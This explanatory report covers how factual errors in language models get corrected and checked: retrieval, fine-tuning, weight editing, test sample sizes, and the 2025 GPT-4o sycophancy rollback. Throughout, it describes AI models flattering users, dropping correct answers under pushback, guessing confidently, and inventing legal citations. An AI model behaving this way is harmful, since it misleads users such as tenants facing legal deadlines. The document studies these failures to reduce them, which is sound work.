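### Yielding is not the same as being correctable

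Models also change their answers in response to unfounded objections. In a 2024 test described in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), models reversed about 46% of their answers after being asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average. The rate varies greatly by model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that pushback without any content flipped 38.6% of usable answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 10.7% from Mistral-7B and 0.8% from Gemma-2-9B.

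*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured bad and good changes of mind separately. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note with evidence for the right answer, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. In another condition, the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

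| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected by the note | Corrected when the note was the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Suppose a user disputes 20 answers, half of them right and half wrong, and the models react at these rates. Llama-3.1-8B would change 13 answers and end up with 9 right, one fewer than it started with. Qwen3-8B would change only 7 and end up with about 14 right. A model that changes its answers more often is therefore not necessarily easier to correct.

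The right-hand column is lower than the one before it for all four models, so they didn't simply follow the user. The same evidence had less effect when it came as an opinion. That is reasonable, but it also means that a lawyer's opinion has less effect when it is correct.

The same problem affects measurements on larger models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 exchanges with eleven frontier models, each with and without one line of pushback. The models that gave way most often when the line asserted the opposite were not generally the ones that did so when it only challenged the answer. When a question had a true answer, one model worked through it again and corrected itself, while another dropped right answers without any written reasoning, but a single flip rate counts both as the same behaviour.

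Even a change to the right answer can be a bad sign if fake evidence caused it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right, but in its tests the user supports both with convincing, invented evidence. If a model changes its answer to the correct "30 days" because of a fake citation, a fake citation for a wrong period would work equally well.

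Developers might therefore train models to stand firm. Ma and colleagues tried this with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answers were ones that stayed correct under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, this reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B yielded by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced the model's use of good evidence by 49 to 54 points. The training made Qwen3-8B yield more often on all four sets of questions.

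Training on both skills at once worked better. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 46.9 points less often and corrected itself 13.5 to 20.1 points more often on questions about obscure people and things. But in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, one skill still improved without the other. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same neurons and attention heads drive both behaviours, which is probably why it is hard to suppress only one. All four models are small, and larger ones may separate the two behaviours more cleanly.

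### Keeping corrections in the prompt

A developer can make a correction outlast a conversation by adding it to the instructions the model receives in every conversation. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, did this for planning problems, such as finding a path through a grid with walls. Their program finds the first illegal step in a plan, obtains the correct output for that step from a simulator, and adds both to the prompt as a short example. After 60 training problems, DeepSeek V3 produced legal plans for 89% of new problems, compared with 59% for the best alternative method.

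These corrections helped with problems that the developers had never corrected. About 2,000 characters of single-step corrections worked far better than 20,000 characters of complete solutions. Rules about walls apply to every path through the same grid, but knowing the period in the Harbour Leases Act doesn't help a model work out the period in another statute. A prompt of factual corrections would mostly fix the facts it lists, and it would need a new line for each one.

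### Through a source the model consults

Retrieval automates this. When a tenant asks about an appeal, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. If the company puts the current Act into the collection, the correction reaches every user whose question leads the search to the Act. The correction lasts as long as the source stays accurate. When Parliament changes the period, someone only has to replace a document. The weights still favour "60", so the error can return whenever the search fails.

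A retrieved passage has to contain the answer to correct most errors. When Tran gave models one retrieved sentence, sentences with the right answer corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors. Sentences without it corrected at most 12%, or 16% under a different scoring method, and in the worst case made 70% of previously correct answers wrong. Retrieving a section of the Act about rent that doesn't contain the answer could therefore do more harm than not searching.

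*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval in longer conversations. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model asks two follow-up questions after each. Outside programming, the tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim, and a judging program opens the source, including PDF files, and checks whether it supports the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims whose source doesn't exist or doesn't support them. For programming, it is the share of replies with an invented package, function or argument.

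| Questions | Claude Opus 4.5 | With web search | GPT-5.2, reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average error rate, but nearly all of the improvement came from research and medicine. On legal cases, which are closest to the running example, search helped Claude moderately and did not help GPT-5.2. Reasoning did help GPT-5.2 on those cases. Without search, its error rate fell from 46.4% with reasoning switched off to 33.5% at the default setting.

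The rates are high partly because the test counts a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, so the 60% doesn't mean that six in ten claims were false. To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the 250 questions in each subject other than programming. On about 120 claims from research answers, their judge agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. That is good for such a tool, but small differences in the table may be noise.

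Search was better at removing invented sources than at making models report real ones correctly. On the research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference fell by 77% (from 28.1% to 6.4%), but the share with unsupported content fell by only 30% (from 73.8% to 51.6%). For Claude Opus 4.5, bad references fell by 82% (from 38.6% to 7.0%) and unsupported content by 65% (from 83.9% to 29.5%). One reason for the gap is that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. A legal assistant with this weakness would cite the real Harbour Leases Act but still get the period wrong, and a lawyer who checked only that the Act exists would miss the error.

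Errors can also spread through the conversation in which the user is trying to correct them. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared in later turns, and hallucination rates rose as conversations about cited facts went on. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes because they process the whole conversation each time. In programming conversations, the rate fell, probably because the questions became narrower. After correcting an error, the lawyer may do better to start a new conversation that contains only the right period.

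Some questions are hard for retrieval because the sources disagree. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. On the hardest set, models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4.1, got almost no answers right. Pham and colleagues chose the questions for their difficulty, so the results don't show how often ordinary searches fail. But a tenant's search could easily return both the current Act and an old guide that gives 60 days.

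Retrieval can also come after the model has answered. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, describe a method that treats the finished answer as a draft:

1. A model splits the draft into single claims, for example the length of the appeal period and the court that hears the appeal.
2. A search program looks for passages about each claim.
3. Another model estimates whether each passage supports or contradicts each claim, and whether the passages agree with one another.
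4. The program combines these estimates into a probability that each claim is true. Above 0.5 the claim counts as true, below 0.5 as false, and at exactly 0.5 as unverified.
5. A model rewrites the draft using the evidence against the false claims, and leaves out the unverified ones.

The program repeats the cycle until the answer is accurate enough or stops improving. In one worked example, the share of supported claims rose from 0.42 to 0.93, but one false claim remained. In the experiments, the method improved accuracy more reliably than the other methods tested. The same assessment program guided the corrections and scored the results, so the scores may be too favourable. The method also removes true statements that the search could not confirm. It corrects each answer without changing the model, so the model will write the same faulty draft for the next tenant who asks.

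### By further training

To remove the error from the model, developers can add the question and its right answer to a training set. Training on that set is called supervised fine-tuning, and it minimises the same loss as pretraining but on chosen examples. If the model gives the right answer, "30", a probability of 0.35, that token contributes −ln 0.35, or 1.05, to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.95 reduces the contribution to 0.05. The change applies in every conversation and lasts until later training overwrites it.

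The loss covers only the wording in the training set, so a correction may not extend to related questions. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" generally could not answer questions that required "B is A". For example, a model trained to say that the Harbour Leases Act allows 30 days may fail to name the Act when asked which statute on harbour leases has a 30-day period. Developers therefore usually add many paraphrases and related questions to the training set.

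The more serious risk is that learning new facts makes the model less reliable about old ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested this on a model from Google's PaLM 2 family. They first measured how reliably the model could answer each question in a large set. Then they trained copies of it on equally sized datasets with different shares of facts it didn't know.

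The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As they learned the unknown facts, they began to get wrong more of the questions that the original model could answer. This damage grew roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts they had learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of it, but the copies had then learned few of the new facts. Early stopping is therefore a poor solution for a developer whose whole purpose is to teach the 30-day period.

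This probably happens because the examples teach a habit as well as a fact. The model had no basis for answering "30 days" before training, yet training rewards it for giving that answer without hesitation. Over thousands of unknown facts, the model practices making confident statements without support. In a smaller experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", and the decline largely disappeared. This fits the explanation, since the questions were the same and only the lesson about when to answer had changed.

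Later work mostly supports the concern. Fan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues in which fine-tuning on human-written answers made models less factual when the answers contained knowledge new to the models. They also cite a warning by Song and colleagues (2025) that reinforcement learning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions.

Pletenev and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?*, used LoRA, a gentler method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Training on a mix of known and new facts gave the best results, but the model still did worse on other question-answering tests. It also became more confident and more willing to guess, seldom declining to answer.

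A new fact can also turn up where it doesn't belong. In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It* (2025), Sun and colleagues trained models on unusual texts and found that distinctive words from them began to appear in answers to unrelated questions. The effect was strongest for words to which the models had assigned a low probability before training. Two changes to the training procedure reduced the effect by 50% to 95%. In the running example, "30" already had a probability of 0.35, which suggests a milder effect than for a more surprising period, though the model might still give 30 days for a neighbouring statute.

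### By editing weights

Fine-tuning adjusts many parameters at once, and the optimisation procedure determines which ones. Locate-and-edit methods try to find where the model stores one fact and rewrite only that fact. The best known is ROME (rank-one model editing), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022). For the Harbour Leases Act, it would work as follows.

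1. **Locating.** The program runs the model on "The Harbour Leases Act allows tenants to appeal within", then runs it again with random noise added to the name of the Act, which destroys the answer. It restores one internal signal at a time from the undisturbed run and records which ones bring the answer back. In the GPT models that Meng and colleagues studied, these were mostly in the middle layers, at the last token of the name.
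2. **Finding the key.** In each layer, a weight matrix *W* turns an input vector, the key, into an output vector, the value. The program averages the key over several texts that end with the name of the Act, which gives *k*<sub>∗</sub>.
3. **Finding the new value.** An optimisation procedure searches for a value *v*<sub>∗</sub> that would make the model answer "30 days", and tries to preserve what else the model associates with the Act.
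4. **Writing.** The program changes *W* so that it turns *k*<sub>∗</sub> into *v*<sub>∗</sub> and disturbs the values for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution. If *C* is a matrix that records how keys vary in ordinary text, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

For any other key *k*, the output changes by the same vector, *v*<sub>∗</sub> − *Wk*<sub>∗</sub>, multiplied by

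$$s(k) = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

This number measures how much of the correction a key receives. It is 1 for the key of the Act itself and 0 for a key that has nothing in common with it. If a statute with a similar name has a key with *s* = 0.6, it receives 60% of the change, which may be enough to change the model's answer for that statute from the correct 60 days to 30. A misspelled or abbreviated name for the Act, which the developers would want to receive the full change, might also have *s* = 0.6, and it would then receive the same 60% as the other statute.

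The formula also shows that a correction could change the model's answers about other facts concerning the same Act. At the last token of the Act's name, the model has not yet processed the words "appeal within", so the key is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about the appeal period or the court. Only the choice of *v*<sub>∗</sub> in the third step protects the model's answer about the court.

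MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), applies the same idea to many facts at once. It solves for all the new key-value pairs together and spreads the change over several layers. Meng and colleagues used it to insert up to 10,000 facts in one batch.

Locating a fact matters less in these methods than their name suggests. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that the layer where tracing placed a fact poorly predicted which layer was best to edit. A successful edit therefore does not necessarily show that the model had stored the fact in the edited layer.

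### What an edit must get right

Researchers check more than the edited sentence. The table shows the usual tests, applied to the running example.

| Test | Question | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The edit itself | How long do tenants have to appeal under the Harbour Leases Act? | 30 days |
| Paraphrase | By when must someone covered by the Act lodge an appeal? | within 30 days |
| Consequence | The decision came on 1 March. Is an appeal on 15 April in time? | no, it is 15 days late |
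| Same subject | Which court hears appeals under the Act? | unchanged |
| Unrelated fact | How long is the period under a different Act that allows 60 days? | 60 days |

A persistent weakness of editing methods is that they often change a stated fact without changing what follows from it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found this in a test of 5,000 edits and their implications. Putting the new fact in the prompt did best. Tenants usually ask about a consequence, such as whether it is too late to file, so an edit that changes only the stated fact leaves much of the harm in place.

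The success rates reported for edits in earlier research were also too high. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested edits on ordinary question-answering data and let the models write their answers freely. The average success rate was 38.5%, against about 96% in earlier reports. Most of the difference came from a shortcut called teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the right answer one token at a time and checks only whether it predicts each next token.

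Suppose the correct answer is "30 days", but the edit has failed and the model would still answer "60 days". Under teacher forcing, the model gets the first token wrong. The tester then gives it "30", and it correctly predicts "days", so it scores 50%. Teacher forcing also ends the test at the length of the correct answer, so a model that would write "30 days, extended to 60 for tenants" gets full marks because the tester never sees the rest.

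Making many edits in sequence causes a different kind of failure, because each edit slightly changes the outputs for unrelated keys and these changes add up. If each edit shifted an unrelated fact by 2% of the amount needed to overturn it, in a random direction, the typical shift would be about 63% of that amount after 1,000 edits (0.02 × √1000) and enough to overturn the fact after 2,500. These numbers are invented, but experiments show a similar pattern. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that models edited repeatedly with ROME or MEMIT first lost earlier edits and other abilities slowly, then broke down abruptly. Yang and colleagues also found that existing methods failed badly after only 1,000 edits.

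Newer methods reduce this damage. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts each edit to directions that the keys of ordinary text hardly use, which keeps *s* close to zero for facts the model should retain. It tolerated long sequences of edits much better than earlier methods. But it doesn't address the problem of consequences, and a developer with thousands of errors to fix would still have to find each one. Weight editing is best suited to a few known errors in a model without access to a reliable source.

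### Repairing a fact and repairing the readiness to guess

Replacing "60 days" with "30 days" doesn't reduce the model's tendency to guess, and reducing it could prevent far more errors. On 1,000 AA-Omniscience questions, GPT-5.5 would give about 370 wrong answers. Teaching it 50 of the facts it lacks, and changing nothing else, would prevent about 43 of those errors. Lowering its hallucination rate from 86% to 36%, the rate that The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gives for Claude Opus 4.7, would prevent about 215 without teaching it any new facts.

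That calculation assumes that the model would decline only questions it would otherwise get wrong. Existing models are less selective. When Tran gave Qwen2.5-7B the option to abstain, it abstained on 94% of its persistent errors, but also on 62% of the answers that had stayed right. At those rates, if 60 of 100 answers were right, about 23 right answers and 2 wrong ones would remain. Rewards that penalise wrong answers are meant to train models to abstain more selectively, but they too can fail on obscure facts.

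In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues found a clue to what triggers abstention. They asked models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but little known. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure but real item has left some traces in the training data, enough to prompt an answer but too few to get it right. This resembles the circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name suppressed the default refusal.

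A factual correction can therefore work against the broader repair. Training on the 30-day period makes the name of the Harbour Leases Act more familiar to the model. If familiarity suppresses refusal, the model may then answer a question about the filing fee that it would previously have declined, even though it has learned nothing about fees. No experiment described here tested this directly, but it would be consistent with the greater confidence that Pletenev and colleagues observed after teaching a model new facts. Developers can guard against this by using the same training set to teach the model to reply "I don't know" to questions about the Act that it cannot answer.

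## Checking that a correction worked

After the update, a tester asks again how long tenants have to appeal under the Harbour Leases Act, and the model answers "30 days". This is weak evidence that the correction worked. The model gave "30" a probability of 0.35 before the correction, so an unchanged model would pass this test about one time in three, and would give three right answers in a row about 4% of the time.

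Commercial assistants vary in the same way. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* describes a study in which Mesut Cicek and colleagues asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business papers. In mid-2025 its accuracy was 80%, but it answered only 72.9% of the hypotheses correctly all ten times. It also recognised only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses, which suggests that it tends to say yes. A test made up mostly of true statements would hide that tendency.

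Repeating the tenant's question a hundred times would show that the answer to this question has changed, but not that anything else has. Developers need three further tests:

- **Fresh cases of the same kind.** These are questions about the Act and other obscure statutes that the developers kept out of training. Once they train on a question, it no longer counts as fresh.
- **Unrelated abilities.** Updates can have side effects, so testers also check things the model could do before.
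- **The same cases after the next update.** Later training can undo a correction.

The second test should also check for the opposite fault. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models in multi-turn conversations, with 390 scenarios where the risk was sycophancy and 110 where the user's situation called for support. A system prompt telling the models to be factual greatly reduced sycophancy in all eight, for example from 27.4% to 3.1% in GPT-6 Astra. But seven of the eight became significantly more likely to withhold appropriate support, and about half of these new failures were severe. A test for sycophancy alone would have missed them. The number of turns also mattered, since 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the model's first reply.

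### How many checks are enough

Suppose the developers put *n* fresh questions to the model, chosen at random from the kind that users ask, and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the checks are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

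The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. With 300 error-free checks, the developers can claim an error rate below 1%, and with 3,000, a rate below 0.1%. They need more checks to support the same claim if they find a few errors.

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Checks needed for "below 1%" | Checks needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
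| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 6,300 |

A good model can easily fail such a test. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% will answer 300 questions without an error only 22% of the time. The developers therefore have to fix the number of checks in advance, because the bound no longer holds if they repeat the test until the model passes.

The checks also have to be independent. If the 300 questions are 30 facts in ten wordings each, and the model gets either all ten wordings of a fact right or all ten wrong, the developers have only 30 independent checks and the bound is about 10%. The bound also covers only the kind of question they sampled, so 3,000 right answers about capital cities are no evidence about appeal periods.

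Mistakes by the checkers weaken the bound further. If they approve 55% of wrong answers, as the raters did in the earlier example, 300 checks that find no errors support only the claim that the error rate is below 2.2%. Automated judges that miss real fixes instead make a successful correction look like a failure.

Measuring an improvement takes even more work. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update cut the error rate from 2% to 1%, developers need roughly 2,300 checks before the update and another 2,300 after it, if the two rounds use different questions.

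### How much the whole loop removes

These tests measure what an update did, but an error has to reach the update first. Suppose users notice 20% of a model's errors and report 30% of those. Reviewers judge 80% of the reports correctly, the update changes 60% of the answers they marked as wrong, and 90% of the changes survive later updates. These numbers are invented. The share of errors that the loop removes is the product:

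$$0.20 \times 0.30 \times 0.80 \times 0.60 \times 0.90 = 0.026$$

Of 1,000 errors, users notice 200 and report 60. Reviewers correctly identify 48 of these, the update changes about 29, and 26 stay corrected. The table shows how many errors the loop would remove if the developers improved only one stage.

| Stage | Rate | Removed if the rate rises by 10 points | Removed if the stage is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
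| Noticing | 20% | 3.9% | 13.0% |
| Reporting | 30% | 3.5% | 8.6% |
| Judging | 80% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Changing the answer | 60% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| Lasting | 90% | 2.9% | 2.9% |

Improving the weakest stage, which in this example is noticing, offers the largest gain. Even if the developers made the last three stages perfect, the loop would remove only 6% of errors, because users never report the other 94%. Confident errors are probably harder to notice than the average error. At a noticing rate of 5%, the loop would remove 0.6% of them.

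Developers can check randomly selected answers against reference answers instead of waiting for complaints. This bypasses the first two stages for the answers in the sample. It takes experts' time, but it finds errors that no user would suspect.

One report can also count for more if the update generalises. If each lasting correction removes *g* similar errors that nobody reported and adds *h* new ones, the net share removed is roughly

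$$0.026 \times (1 + g - h)$$

With nine similar errors removed and none added, this is 26%, twice what noticing every error would achieve. If each correction adds one new error and fixes no others, the net gain is zero. Teaching the model the appeal period in one statute gives a *g* close to zero, while teaching it to abstain on statutes it doesn't know could give a much higher *g*.

### An update that passed its tests

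In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The update had done well in testing, but it made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, the longer of which is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum,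 quotes the company's earlier, shorter explanation of 29 April that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations it used to approve launches measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

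The A/B test was a poor check because it relied on much the same evidence as the new reward. If users' ratings favour agreeable answers, training on them makes the model more agreeable, which then raises its score in a test based on ratings. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely without revealing the problem. The shop experiment by Liang and colleagues had the same flaw, since satisfaction rose as the assistant's claims became less reliable.

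OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Over the next two days it monitored user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

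The rollback was quick, probably because the fault showed up in ordinary conversations and OpenAI still had the earlier model. Only someone who knew the Act would notice a wrong appeal period. Rolling back undoes a bad correction, but it also discards whatever the update had improved, so a good correction still has to be made.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the second, it promised changes to testing, including new tests for sycophancy. It had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, but it now said that problems like these could block a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions.

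Testing after every stage of training could locate this kind of fault earlier. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on 13 saved versions of models from five open families. Every post-trained version dropped stated answers when the user objected, but base models rarely did. A developer who tested only the finished model would not know which stage to change.

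### Invented citations in court

Many users could see that GPT-4o had changed, but an invented court case looks much like a real one until someone searches for it. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) is a public list of court decisions in cases where a language model produced false material, usually fake citations. The list had 1,455 cases in May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the AI vendor Vaquill. It grew by roughly five cases a day, the same rate that Fortune (2026) reported in May. A year earlier, such cases had appeared two or three times a month.

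The list doesn't show that models have become less accurate. More people may be using them for legal work, and courts may be looking harder for invented cases. The list also leaves out every false citation that no court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings had no false citations.

A case enters the list only after the error has appeared in a filing and reached a court. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister in London based an argument on a ruling that an AI tool had invented. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that this is one of at least 25 cases from England and Wales in 2026 that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found.

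Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a federal court in Mississippi that issued an order containing a non-existent appeal decision, made-up declarations and invented passages of legislation. Suspicions arose only after the court issued the order, and in October 2026 an appeals court moved the case to another judge. The Harbour Leases Act error is the same kind of error as the invented legislation.

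Many of the people who file such citations have no legal training. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports a separate Canadian count of 284 decisions by 4 November, 230 of which involved rulings that don't exist. In 83% of the decisions examined, the person had no lawyer. A tenant without a lawyer is unlikely to notice a wrong deadline before the court does.

A judge who rejects an invented citation corrects the filing but not the model. The developers learn of the error only if someone reports it or they read the judgment themselves, so an error that has been noticed can still be lost at the reporting stage. Public lists like Charlotin's could help developers because the courts have already done the hard work of establishing that the citations are false.

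### Weaknesses that faded and weaknesses that grew

Newer models have also improved greatly at citations. Walters and Wilder (2023) found that 55% of the references in ChatGPT's literature reviews were fake. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented a reference.

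This was one of 50 widely cited findings that the two Stanford researchers retested on 20 models, which eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and compared the effect's strength in September 2026 with the original result. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

| Result | Findings | Examples |
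|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | miscounting letters, inventing references, giving up right answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | the reversal curse, hallucinations in niche subjects, invented software packages |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | praise that follows the user's preference, judges that favour their own text, uneven random numbers |

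UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which relays a report in *Nature*, gives an average of about 16 months from publication to expiry. This average covers only the findings that expired, so it doesn't mean a typical weakness disappears in 16 months. Queen and Zou published the study online without peer review.

News reports that sycophancy has grown are only partly right. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer hold, and the only one that has grown stronger is that models match their praise to the user's preference. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a broader measure and found that every model it tested was sycophantic, with no significant trend since 2024.

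The study is good evidence that such weaknesses are not permanent, but weaker evidence that feedback removed them. Larger models, better data and longer reasoning could have had the same effect, and the study did not separate these causes. UA.News reports that models stopped overcomplicating simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the habit. Six weeks is very little time to retrain a model in response to a paper, so the improvement was probably already under way. Developers may also have trained on the published test questions, in which case models could answer those questions correctly and still have the wider problem.

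Other tests show less progress. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) repeated a 2025 experiment in which a model wrote diary-style entries about a real person's life from little more than a quotation for each day. The entries from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 failed a comparison with the documented record on all 60 days in the sample, as the 2025 model's had. By the same arithmetic as before, 60 failures out of 60 support a failure rate above 95%. The prompt required details that the models had no information about, and a model that has never been given the Act is in the same position. Queen and Zou also classed the finding that models hallucinate in niche subjects as weakened rather than expired.

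Fake references have also become more common in published research, although the newest models rarely invent them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented ones. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of these. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports a study that found a fake reference in one paper in 435 in early 2026, up from one in 1,600 in 2023.

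These results are compatible because many authors use older models and papers take months to appear. Use has also grown. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1% while people ask for 20 times as many references, the number of fake references doubles. An improvement in the latest model therefore doesn't show that users encounter fewer errors.

### Testing again after the next update

To check whether a correction has lasted, developers have to repeat the old test on a new model, ideally alongside the old one. Outside researchers often can't run the old model because it has been withdrawn. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested models in May and June 2026 and found in August that ten of the fifteen it named were no longer available. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found a longer gap, averaging 546 days, between a paper's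 publication and the retirement of a model it cited, among models with a known retirement date. Testers who save the questions, settings and full answers can at least compare a new model with the old record.

A retest can also fail for reasons other than a lost correction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) examined claims that GPT-4 had become worse and found no evidence of lost ability. Its behaviour had changed for certain prompts, and slightly different prompts brought the ability out. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, eight of the 11 newer models probed failed under a tight length limit but returned valid output under a looser one. Testers should therefore try several wordings and settings before they conclude that "60 days" has come back.

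### Conditions for a working loop

The failures in these cases suggest what developers need to do for a correction loop to work:

1. **Look for errors that nobody has reported.** Courts found invented citations only after people had filed them, and noticing is the stage where the example loop loses most errors.
2. **Collect corrections that others have made.** A court ruling corrects a filing, but it doesn't reach the model unless someone passes it on.
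3. **Check against something other than the reward.** OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' approval and then relied partly on users' approval to test it.
4. **Use enough fresh, independent questions.** An unchanged model would give the tenant the right answer about one time in three.
5. **Test for the opposite fault.** The instruction that reduced sycophancy also made most models withhold support that users needed.
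6. **Give testers' doubts the power to delay a release.** Some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that the company's measurements had missed.
7. **Keep the old model and the test records.** OpenAI could reverse its update within about a day because it still had the previous version, whereas researchers whose models had disappeared could not repeat their tests.
8. **Measure the errors that users encounter.** Fake references became more common in published papers while the newest models almost stopped inventing them.
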